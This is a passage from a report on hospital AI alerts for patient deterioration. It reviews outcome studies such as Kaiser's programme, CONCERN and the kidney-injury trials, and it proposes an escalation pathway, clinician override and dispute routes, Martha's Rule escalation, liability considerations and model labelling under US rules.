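*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a model used at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, which sends an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. Ward staff don't see the score. A specially trained remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can begin treatment, transfer the patient to intensive care or request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that the response has followed the programme's standards.

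The model has 49% sensitivity and generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients, about half the rate of red alerts from the ward tool. The 12-hour warning leaves time for the handovers. At active hospitals, the rapid response nurses were on duty at all hours and had no regular patients, a staffing arrangement many hospitals could not afford.

Escobar compared 15,487 stays with alerts at 19 hospitals with 28,462 stays in which the model would have alerted if the programme had been running. Patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% CI 0.78 to 0.90).

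The hospitals started the programme at different times, which helps separate its effect from a general decline in deaths. But only the first three started in random order. Practical and geographical considerations determined the order of the other 16, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the first launch. If hospitals improved at different rates for other reasons, the programme's estimated effect could include some of that improvement.

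### TREWS and a quick response

TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate each sepsis alert and confirm or reject it. The main outcome study, at five hospitals, compared patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not. Libnanews' *In ospedale, un avviso AI non è sufficiente per rilevare la sepsi* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with quick confirmation.

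Since every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study is about responding quickly to alerts rather than having them. The main threat to its validity is that clinicians confirm some kinds of case faster, and those patients may be less likely to die anyway. Suppose that 500 patients have typical sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 500 have atypical sepsis, of whom 16% die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the atypical ones. Mortality is then 12% with quick confirmation and 14.5% without it, even if speed has no effect. Adjustment removes this gap only if the record shows which cases are atypical.

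The same question applies to COMPOSER's data. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would notify the doctor, but nurses presumably chose that reply when the infection was most obvious.

### CONCERN and the whole team

CONCERN is the only one of these deterioration tools for which this report cites a randomized trial. Its model uses data on how nurses document care, because worried nurses check patients more often and write more comments. The tool shows the whole team a coloured risk level and lets them decide how to respond. This in effect alerts doctors to nurses' concerns that they might not have heard.

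The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to the tool or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the tool, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which could be how the tool helped.

A 42% reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a display with no required response. The trial randomized only 74 units, which is less reliable than randomizing thousands of individual patients because units differ greatly in how sick their patients are. Adjustment reduced the difference in deaths but left it large. Doctors who work on several units may also have carried habits from one group to the other, which would have made the tool look less effective than it is. The result is encouraging, but another trial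 should repeat it before a hospital relies on a display without a defined response.

Intensive care transfers are a poor measure of success for these programmes. Researchers reported fewer deaths in all three, but transfers rose with CONCERN, stayed about the same at RWJBarnabas, and were lower with the programme at Kaiser (17.7% compared with 20.9%, before adjustment).

### Kidney injury alerts

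Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have had more rigorous tests and worse results. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For half of them, the clinician opening the chart saw a pop-up about the injury with a set of standard orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the other group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

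At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. This difference may be due to chance, because these hospitals had only 765 of the trial's patients, and splitting a trial by hospital can make one comparison look alarming. The alerts changed some aspects of care, but Wilson and colleagues could not trace the deaths to those changes. The difference is still too large to dismiss, so a hospital should not assume that an extra alert is harmless.

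Inaccurate prediction can't explain these results, because the alert applied a standard definition to blood tests and reported an injury that had already begun. The weakness had to be in the response, which later trials tried to make more specific.

In 2023, Wilson and colleagues reported a trial of 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. An alert named the drugs and suggested stopping them. Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs for 61% of patients with the alert and 56% without it. The injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

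In the KAT-AKI trial (Aklilu and colleagues, 2024), a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each of 4,003 patients and wrote individual recommendations, but the treating teams saw them for only half of the patients. Teams carried out 34% of the recommendations within a day when they saw them and 24% when they did not. Patients whose teams saw the recommendations did no better: 19.8% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% of the other patients.

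Specific advice therefore changed what doctors did only slightly, and they still did not carry out two-thirds of the individual recommendations. Few treatments can reverse kidney injury, also, whereas a patient with sepsis can get antibiotics. A hospital should include an alert only if someone can name an effective treatment that the alert could help patients get sooner.

### Does the model or the pathway help?

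These studies can't show how much of any benefit comes from the model, because patients in each programme got both a model and a response, while the comparison patients usually got neither. At Kaiser, for example, the extra rapid response nurses might have saved lives with a much simpler score.

An executive at RWJBarnabas told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That may well be right, but the study doesn't show it, because no hospital in the study combined the partnership with a different algorithm.

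Some indirect evidence supports his view. Edelson (2024) compared six early warning scores on the same patients at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The Epic index was one of the weakest, ranking below NEWS2, which a nurse can add up by hand. Its discrimination was 0.81, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*. If RWJBarnabas did reduce deaths, it used a mediocre model and a strong response. The kidney trials had accurate detection but a weak response, and found no benefit. Since the diseases and study designs also differ, this only suggests that the response matters more than the model's accuracy.

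Another kind of study keeps the model the same and varies whether staff see its output. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes one in which software generated alerts for all the patients, but staff received the alerts for only some of them. Patients whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and were less likely to die. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the comparison doesn't show whether a simpler score would have done as well.

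Separating the two effects would take four groups of wards. Two groups would use NEWS2 and two would use the new model, and one group in each pair would also have a dedicated response team. If the team reduced deaths equally with either score, the hospital should pay for nurses before it pays for new software.

### Who should receive the alert

Trials that randomly assign alerts to different recipients and measure deaths are hard to find, so the choice of recipient depends mostly on what each one can do.

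| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Can repeat a doubtful reading within minutes | Usually has to persuade a doctor to act |
| Treating doctor | Knows the patient's history and can order treatment | May be on another ward or in the middle of a procedure |
| Dedicated team | Has critical care skills and protected time | Costs more, and doesn't know the patient |
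| Remote reviewer | Keeps many false alerts away from the ward | Can't examine the patient, and adds a handover |

Boussina and colleagues chose nurses to receive the alert because nurses open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. This reason would be weaker if the alert went to a phone.

Alerting the treating doctor can work, despite the results of the kidney trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomized trial of 15,965 patients in which doctors received a warning if a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the other group died.

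The evidence for a dedicated team is the most consistent, since both RWJBarnabas and Kaiser used one. But a team that works only in the daytime can't respond at night, and ward staff may come to leave sick patients to it. A remote reviewer makes sense when one nurse can cover several hospitals and the warning comes hours ahead. If the ward tool's lower threshold produced 163 alerts a day across 1,000 beds, reviewing each for five minutes would take about 14 hours a day.

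Several people can see an alert as long as only one of them is responsible for it at any time. Sending it to everyone without choosing who is responsible recreates the problem of the man with pneumonia, whose nurse and doctor each left him to the other.

### The ward tool's pathway

With the ward tool, the bedside nurse responds first to a red alert, because most red alerts are false and the nurse can quickly repeat the observations. The rapid response team is the backup.

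| | Red | Amber | No score because of missing or unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The patient's nurse, by phone | The nurse in charge, on the ward list | The patient's nurse, on the ward list |
| First action | Repeat the observations and check on the patient | Read the latest observations and ask the patient's nurse about any concern | Take the missing reading or repeat the unusual one |
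| Time limit | 15 minutes | The next list review, at most 4 hours away | 30 minutes |
| Next step | If still red, or the nurse is worried, a doctor examines the patient within 30 minutes | More frequent observations, or a call to the doctor | Follow the new score, or examine the patient if there is still none |
| If nobody responds | After 15 minutes, the nurse in charge takes over. If the doctor misses the next 30, the rapid response team does | The list marks the review as overdue and the site's senior nurse takes over | The nurse in charge takes over |
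| Who closes it | The doctor, or the nurse if the repeat is no longer red and she isn't worried | The nurse in charge | The nurse who resolves it |

The nurse receives the red alert for the man with pneumonia at 14:00. She repeats his observations by 14:15, and his risk level is still red. The software then alerts the doctor, who is busy with an admission. At 14:45 nobody has recorded an examination, so the software alerts the rapid response team. The nurse doesn't have to decide whether to complain about a colleague, and she can call the team herself at any point.

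After examining the patient, the doctor closes the alert by recording what she found, what will happen next and when someone will see the patient again. This starts the four-hour pause on repeat alerts. By contrast, DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a tool that pauses for six hours after sending a page, whether or not anyone has answered.

If the ward also uses NEWS2, staff should follow whichever response is more urgent. A patient with a NEWS2 score of 7 needs an emergency assessment even if the ward tool gives a risk of 2%.

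The table shows the estimated staff time for a 30-bed ward over 24 hours, assuming every red patient is still red after the repeat observations.

| Task | Patients a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse repeats observations after a red alert | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Doctor examines the patient and records a plan | 1.8 | 30 | 55 |
| Nurse takes four extra hourly sets of observations | 1.8 | 20 | 37 |
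| Nurse in charge reviews an amber patient | 3.1 | 5 | 15 |

That is nearly two hours a day, or about four hours for each flagged patient who goes on to have the event. Missing scores could add another half-hour if they were as common as they were with COMPOSER. If the repeat observations clear a quarter of red alerts, the doctor's share falls to about 41 minutes.

Some hours will be busier than the average. A doctor covering five such wards overnight would spend more than two hours on red alerts. If alerts arrive at random, about 1 in 6 will be followed by another while she is still with the first patient. The rapid response team therefore has to be able to take some of these calls at night, and the hospital should confirm before launch that it can. The hospital should also track deaths and length of stay among patients who never trigger an alert, as Escobar did at Kaiser, because some of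 the time spent on flagged patients will be taken from their care.

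## Let users disagree, override and escalate

The ward tool's pathway sets out who responds to a red alert, but it doesn't yet cover a doctor who thinks the alert is wrong, or a nurse who is worried about a patient the tool hasn't flagged. A single "disagree" button would not be enough, because people who disagree with a score may need different things.

### Four routes

A doctor who has examined a flagged patient and found him well needs to be able to override the output for that patient. A junior doctor who isn't sure needs a second opinion. If a nurse wants intensive care to see a patient with pneumonia and the doctor wants to wait until morning, they need someone to settle the dispute. If a patient's home ventilator makes his breathing rate meaningless, someone needs to report that the tool still scores it, or the next patient with a ventilator will get the same useless score.

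| Route | Who may use it | Record | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override for this patient | The patient's nurse or doctor | The reason, the plan and the time of the next review | No approval needed. The nurse in charge checks within 4 hours that staff are following the plan |
| Second opinion | Any nurse or doctor | The question, the answer and who gave it | The senior doctor on call, by phone within 15 minutes |
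| Dispute within the team | Any member of staff | Each person's view in a sentence, and the decision | The rapid response team, at the bedside within 30 minutes |
| Fault report | Anyone who uses the tool | A copy of the screen, the readings and the software version, saved automatically | The tool's safety lead, by the next working day, or within 30 minutes if the fault could affect several patients |

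The times are starting guesses that a hospital should test. While staff wait for a second opinion or a decision on a dispute, they should follow the more cautious plan.

Anyone may do more than the tool suggests without asking permission. Doing less is riskier, so the pathway still allows only a doctor to close an alert that stays red.

### How doctors rejected unsafe advice in a simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors reject dangerous advice at a simulated bedside. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis (228 trials in total) and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw doses that supposedly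 came from an AI, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give those doses automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The share of unsafe recommendations stopped rises to 92% if we assume that senior doctors would have rejected the dose whenever a physician asked for their help.

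These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than real work. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. Nobody was under time pressure. A ward score at half its correct value would be much harder to spot than a huge overdose.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the "safe" doses, so an override is weak evidence of a fault. Those stops were not necessarily mistakes, because the physicians' own first choices varied widely. If only 5% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved in the same way, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones in every 1,000, so only 13% of the stops would involve an unsafe recommendation.

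Junior physicians (under five years in intensive care) asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations on their own (79%, against 83% for seniors), but the two groups did about the same when requests for help were counted (94% for juniors and 91% for seniors). The 79% and 83% can't average to the overall 83%, so at least one figure is slightly off. Help therefore seems to have made up for inexperience, provided that someone was available to give it.

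Juniors would probably ask for help less often on a real night than in the simulation, because they would have to wake a consultant rather than just say yes to a question. If they still asked for help with 70% of red alerts, a doctor covering five wards would make three or four calls a night. The hospital should check that the senior doctor on call can take that many.

Eye-tracking, which worked for half the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations or go back to the monitor or chart to find out what was wrong. The ward tool's override screen should therefore show the latest readings beside the question about why the user disagrees.

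Colleagues can also talk a doctor out of a correct decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe dose but then agreed to accept it. Two reversals are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they support sending disputes to someone who will examine the patient, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is more persuasive.

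### When the tool is silent but someone is worried

All of this assumes that the tool has produced something to disagree with. The tool raised no alert for the 58-year-old man whose wife said he wasn't himself, so an override button would not have helped her or the nurse.

England has a national scheme for this situation, called Martha's Rule. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after staff did not act on concerns her parents had raised. According to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es*, a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under the rule, staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can request a review from a different team, and so can patients, families and carers.

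NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. NHS England, which runs the scheme, published the figures as management information and warned against using them to compare methods of escalation.

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
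| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and another 45% led to some other change in treatment. Many of the calls that weren't about acute deterioration were also useful. More than 3,000 raised other clinical concerns, such as delayed tests or medication, and a similar number were about poor communication.

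From June 2025, hospitals recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 81% of these calls, the score would not have triggered escalation. Of those patients, 69% then had a transfer or a change in treatment.

These figures show that worried people find patients whom a score has not flagged, and that doctors often change those patients' treatment afterwards. They do not show that early warning scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because people call when nobody has responded, and a high score usually brings a response. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate and the score catches 900. Staff respond to nearly all of the 900, so only 19 lead to a call. Of the 100 the score missed, 81 lead to a call. So 81% of the calls are about patients the score missed, although it missed only 10% of patients.

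The workload seems manageable. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each, although some sites had not yet started the scheme on every ward.

Staff calls under Martha's Rule suggest that doctors and nurses also need a way to bypass their own colleagues. In *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, Luck reports that Martha's parents told LBC these calls are evidence of "hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged". The call data don't record why staff called, but a nurse would have had little reason to call if the doctor had listened.

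A phone line helps only people who know about it and feel able to use it. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that an interim evaluation at three early-adopting hospitals found barriers for several groups, including people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or face language difficulties. In a linked survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of the scheme, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know about it. The daily question to patients matters because it reaches people who would never ring. The evaluation also found that patients needed a clearer explanation of what the hospital had done after a call.

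The main risk with the ward tool is that staff will use a low score to turn a caller away. The person who answers should arrange the review before looking at the score. The tool should save the score with the record of the call so that an auditor can find the patients the tool missed.

### Collect reasons that lead to an action

Hospitals often ask users to give a reason before they close an alert. A tired doctor who has to pick one from a list before she can open the patient's chart will pick whatever is at the top. Asking too often can also make people avoid the system. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 poll of 202 US nurses by the market research firm Black Book Research. Of those nurses, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts.

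The ward tool should therefore prompt for a reason only when someone closes a red alert without following the pathway. It should never do so for amber patients, or when staff decide to do more than the tool suggests. The prompt should appear after the doctor has seen the patient and should not block anything else on the screen.

Each reason should also trigger an action. In the study of kidney disease alerts described earlier, most users who overrode the alert said what they would do next, such as repeating the measurement. Software can check that kind of answer. If a nurse chooses "a reading was wrong", the tool should prompt for the new reading and rescore the patient. Choosing "This tool should not score this patient" should send a fault report without requiring a second form.

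An auditor can estimate how many answers are genuine. Warning signs are a first option that everyone chooses, answers given within a second or two, and "a reading was wrong" selected with no new reading taken in the next 15 minutes. If these are common, the hospital should shorten the list or ask less often. Making the box compulsory on more alerts would only produce more bad data.

### Use the reasons to find faults

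Staff's reasons for overriding alerts mean little until someone compares them with the patients' outcomes. Suppose that staff override 400 red alerts on patients with an average predicted risk of 20%.

| Reason | Overrides | Event within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A reading was wrong | 120 | 2 (2%) |
| These readings are usual for this patient | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| The right treatment is already under way | 120 | 26 (22%) |
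| The patient looks well | 60 | 12 (20%) |

Staff were right about the first two groups. If 90 of the 120 wrong readings came from one ward, the hospital should check that ward's monitors before it looks for a fault in the model. The second group suggests that the tool overestimates risk in some kind of patient, perhaps people with chronic lung disease whose oxygen is always low. The developers should check the tool's calibration for those patients.

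In the third group, the tool's predictions were correct but came late. The fourth group is the most worrying because the patients who looked well had the event as often as the tool predicted. With only 60 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 32%, but even 11% is too high for staff to rely on how a patient looks.

The comparison may make an override look more accurate than it was. The event includes transfer to intensive care, and a doctor who has just recorded that a patient is fine may be slower to request a transfer. The auditor should therefore also look at deaths and at the patient's next few sets of observations.

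Records of overridden red alerts also leave out patients the tool failed to flag. The hospital should therefore review every unflagged patient who deteriorated after a nurse, doctor or relative recorded a concern. If several had new confusion, for example, the model may lack a good measure of it.

Staff may stop giving honest reasons for overrides if managers use those reasons to judge individuals. In the Black Book poll, 51% of nurses said their employers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss. A hospital should keep override reasons out of appraisals. Serious incidents will still need investigating, but the investigation should start from the patient's care, not from a ranking of who overrides most.

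### Whether nurses have the authority to override

An override button is of little use to nurses who expect to get in trouble for using it. In the same poll, only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. In workplaces that used scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores to reflect their judgement. In workplaces where software assessed things such as pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change its assessments.

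The union has a strong interest in the survey's result. It has called for a pause in the use of AI in health care, and Mills Rodrigo explains in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that it wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead. Its press release gives no sampling method or response rate, so members who were already unhappy with AI may have been more likely to reply.

The 40% is also hard to interpret, because being unable to change a score is different from being unable to override it. If a nurse could edit the ward tool's 22% to 5%, the next doctor would see a number that hadn't come from a model or been covered by a calibration check. The nurse needs to be able to record her disagreement beside the score and act on it. But a fixed score does take away authority when another decision follows from it automatically. Half the nurses in the survey said their employers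 used software to calculate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the result didn't match their own assessment.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, reports similar complaints. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real accounts, who can't find anyone able to override the software that sets her shifts. The sample was 16 nurses in focus groups and about 60 at a workshop, all members of National Nurses United (El Financiero, *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos*, 2026). Wells and Park acknowledge they can't tell how common these experiences are.

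HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, owns the scheduling software, Timpani, and developed it with Palantir. One nurse in Missouri said nobody at his hospital could change the schedule. HCA replied that its nurse leaders can modify or override schedules when patient care requires it, and that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the software. HCA has an interest in defending software it uses in more than 130 hospitals. A later union survey of 256 Timpani users reported more understaffed shifts, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless.

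Both accounts of the override may be true, since a manager could have the authority without the nurse on the ward knowing who that manager is. Timpani doesn't predict deterioration, so it isn't direct evidence about clinical scores, but the same problem could easily arise with a score used on a ward. The ward tool should name the person on duty who can settle a dispute and give their phone number.

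Nurses have also complained about sepsis prediction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Epic's sepsis model became hospital policy despite its weaknesses, and nurses then had to deal with it. Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the model, and that its second version performs better. This reply doesn't address whether a nurse may disregard an alert she thinks is wrong.

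The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. The ward tool gives them less authority than that, because a nurse can't close an alert alone while the score is still red. But she can call the rapid response team against a doctor's wishes, which seems more important for the patient's safety.

### How liability may influence the decision

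Fear of being sued could also push a doctor to follow alerts even when she is usually right to override them. Suppose she overrides 100 red alerts on patients she has examined, and is right about 95. The other five deteriorate, and their records contain warnings she overrode. If she had followed all 100 alerts, she would have ordered 95 unnecessary sets of tests, but few patients sue over an extra blood test.

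Mock-jury experiments partly support this. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar benefit.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a comparable experiment about radiologists in 2025. Participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame on the radiologist in some versions of the case. This is another reason to keep "about 20 in 100 flagged patients" in the message, since a court would then see that most flags are not followed by the event.

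These participants read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the full record and argue with each other. Most disputes never reach a jury. Both experiments also involved a diagnosis or treatment, and a jury might see a 22% risk differently.

Decided cases offer much less guidance. US malpractice cases usually depend on whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha analysed the law in 2024, they found so few decisions about AI in patient care that they relied largely on lawsuits over older software. Nobody can yet confidently predict how courts will treat a doctor who overrides a risk score. The American Nurses Association (2026) lists unclear accountability and liability among the main risks of AI for nurses.

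*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, recruited through email lists, about responsibility for AI that prescribes drugs by itself. Respondents read cases that had ended badly and rated how responsible each of five parties was. They held organisations more responsible than individuals, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had passed the case to a clinician and the clinician had agreed with it. The results don't predict what a court would decide, because prescribers have an interest in not being liable and the survey wasn't about predictive tools.

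A hospital might misuse an override button by blaming a doctor for not overriding an alert, even if she had nine other patients and no time to think. The hospital should state in writing that staff may override in good faith, and should accept responsibility for faults in the tool and for staffing. A short note of what the doctor found and planned probably also protects her better than closing the alert without comment, although no experiment cited here tested that.

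### The ward tool's disagreement controls

Every patient's page has the same four buttons, whether or not the patient has a flag:

> **Change the plan for this patient**
>
> **Get a second opinion:** senior doctor on call, with name and number
>
> **We disagree about this patient:** calls the rapid response team
>
> **Report a fault in this tool**

The first button opens a short form, with the latest readings and their times at the top and no answer selected:

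> **What did you find?**
>
> A reading was wrong. Enter the new one.
>
> These readings are usual for this patient.
>
> The right treatment is already under way.
>
> The patient has agreed limits on treatment.
>
> I examined the patient and judge the risk to be lower.
>
> This tool should not score this patient. (Sends a fault report.)
>
> Something else, in a few words.
>
> **What happens next, and when will someone see the patient again?**

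The original score stays on the screen with the override beside it, so the next shift can see both. After an override, repeat alerts follow the same rules as after any other recorded review.

If a nurse answers "yes" to "Are you worried about this patient?" and there is no red flag, the tool offers to call the doctor, with the same time limit and backup as for a red alert. On a 30-bed ward with six rounds of observations a day, a "yes" to 2 in 100 questions would produce three to four such calls a day, about twice the number of red alerts. The hospital should count these calls during testing and plan to have enough doctors to answer them. If the hospital asked nurses to answer "yes" less often, it would lose warnings that the tool can't give.

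Patients and families have no access to the screen, so they need a notice by the bed, in the languages the ward's patients speak:

> **Are you worried that you or your relative is getting worse?** Tell the nurse. If you are still worried, call this number, day or night. A different team will come within 30 minutes and tell you what they found and what they will do. You do not need anyone's permission to call.

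## Write the label behind the output and meet the rules

The ward tool's screen has room for only a few lines about one patient, so the tool's overall performance, the data behind it and its known faults belong one click away, in a document that developers call a label or model card. A doctor might open it once, when a score puzzles her, but the people who buy the tool, investigate a fault report or audit it a year later need it far more.

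### Two templates

Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published the best-known template in 2020, in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page Model Facts label has sections for what the model predicts and for whom, how well it performed, how to use it, and warnings. The warnings include settings where staff should not use the model and signs that they should stop using it altogether. Their worked example describes Duke's sepsis model.

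The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, offers a longer template called the Applied Model Card, which the developer fills in. It also has entries for who paid for the tool and how the developer tried to reduce bias and will maintain the software.

A hospital can use both. The supplier's card is evidence to check before buying. The hospital should then write its own one-page label for staff, because only the hospital knows how the tool performs on its wards and whom to ring about a fault.

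### The ward tool's label

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Owner | The tool's safety lead, with name and phone number, and the supplier's contact for faults |
| Version | Model 2.1. Alert thresholds last changed on 1 June 2026 |
| Purpose | Estimates the risk of intensive care or death within 24 hours for adults on general wards. Not for maternity patients, intensive care patients or those receiving comfort care only. A low score is no reason to reduce observations or stop treatment |
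| Training data | 400,000 stays at six hospitals, 2019–2023. Staff could not see the scores |
| Local validation | 10,000 patients on this hospital's wards, January–April 2026, with scores hidden from staff. 200 had the event. The red threshold caught 120 of them and flagged 490 other patients. Of 400 patients who scored about 20%, 80 had the event |
| Subgroups | Under 65: caught 27 of 50 events. 65 and over: caught 93 of 150. Dialysis: 2 events in 60 patients, too few to judge |
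| Known failures | A home ventilator makes the breathing rate meaningless. Readings taken just after exercise can raise the score sharply |
| Last check | 1 September 2026, by the safety lead. Next check due 1 December 2026 |
| Stop using if | The record system changes how it stores any reading the tool uses, until someone has repeated the local check |

The version includes the thresholds because changing them affects what staff experience even if the model stays the same. Without the date of a threshold change, an auditor who sees alerts double in June might blame the model.

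The subgroup entry gives counts instead of percentages. With only 50 events in the younger group, the difference between 54% sensitivity under 65 and 62% over 65 could easily be due to chance, but the percentages make it look like a finding about age. A percentage for dialysis patients would also mislead readers.

Suppliers often describe their training data by its size, but a hospital can't judge from that whether the tool suits its patients. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 describes an example in which software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is labelled as trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The agency considers this label inadequate because clinicians can't see from it whether the developers tested the software on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

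### Whether anyone reads the label

It is hard to find published trials that measure whether clinicians open such labels or make better decisions after reading them. The closest evidence, the 2026 review of 45 studies, is discouraging because it found that explaining a particular decision helped clinicians more than describing the model in general terms.

The claim that clinicians ignore labels comes mainly from the debate over a US rule that required them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024. From January 2025, any certified system that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog commentary, these covered the tool's developer and funder,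 intended use, known risks, training data, validation and monitoring. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen itself, by drilling down or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

ONC has since withdrawn all of these requirements through a final rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The requirements end on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied on developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

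ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the attributes during care, since a doctor with nine alerts in a night won't read through 31 entries. But the developers who reported this also bore the cost of the rule. The number of clinicians who open a label is also a poor measure of its value. Suppose 1,000 clinicians use a tool and five people sit on the committee that approves it. If only those five read the label, 99.5% of its potential readers have ignored it, yet it may have kept the hospital from buying a bad tool.

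Nonalgorithmic similarly says that the label's real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. Hospitals seem to agree. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label when writing to ONC about the proposal.

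US hospitals will now have to get this information through their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) makes this point about the removed requirements in general. A hospital that buys the ward tool should require a completed model card before purchase and a new one with every update. It should also require the supplier to report faults that other hospitals find, since a hospital with 60 dialysis patients in its test may miss a problem that is obvious among 6,000.

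### The FDA's four criteria

Certification is separate from the regulation of medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It isn't binding, and a supplier can take another approach that satisfies the law, but it shows which tools the agency intends to oversee.

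| To escape regulation as a device, the software must | Does the ward tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern | Doubtful, because of hourly observations |
| 2. Display or analyse medical information | Yes, unless the observations count as a pattern |
| 3. Support a health professional or offer recommendations | No, because it gives one specific output |
| 4. Let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | No, because the decision is urgent |

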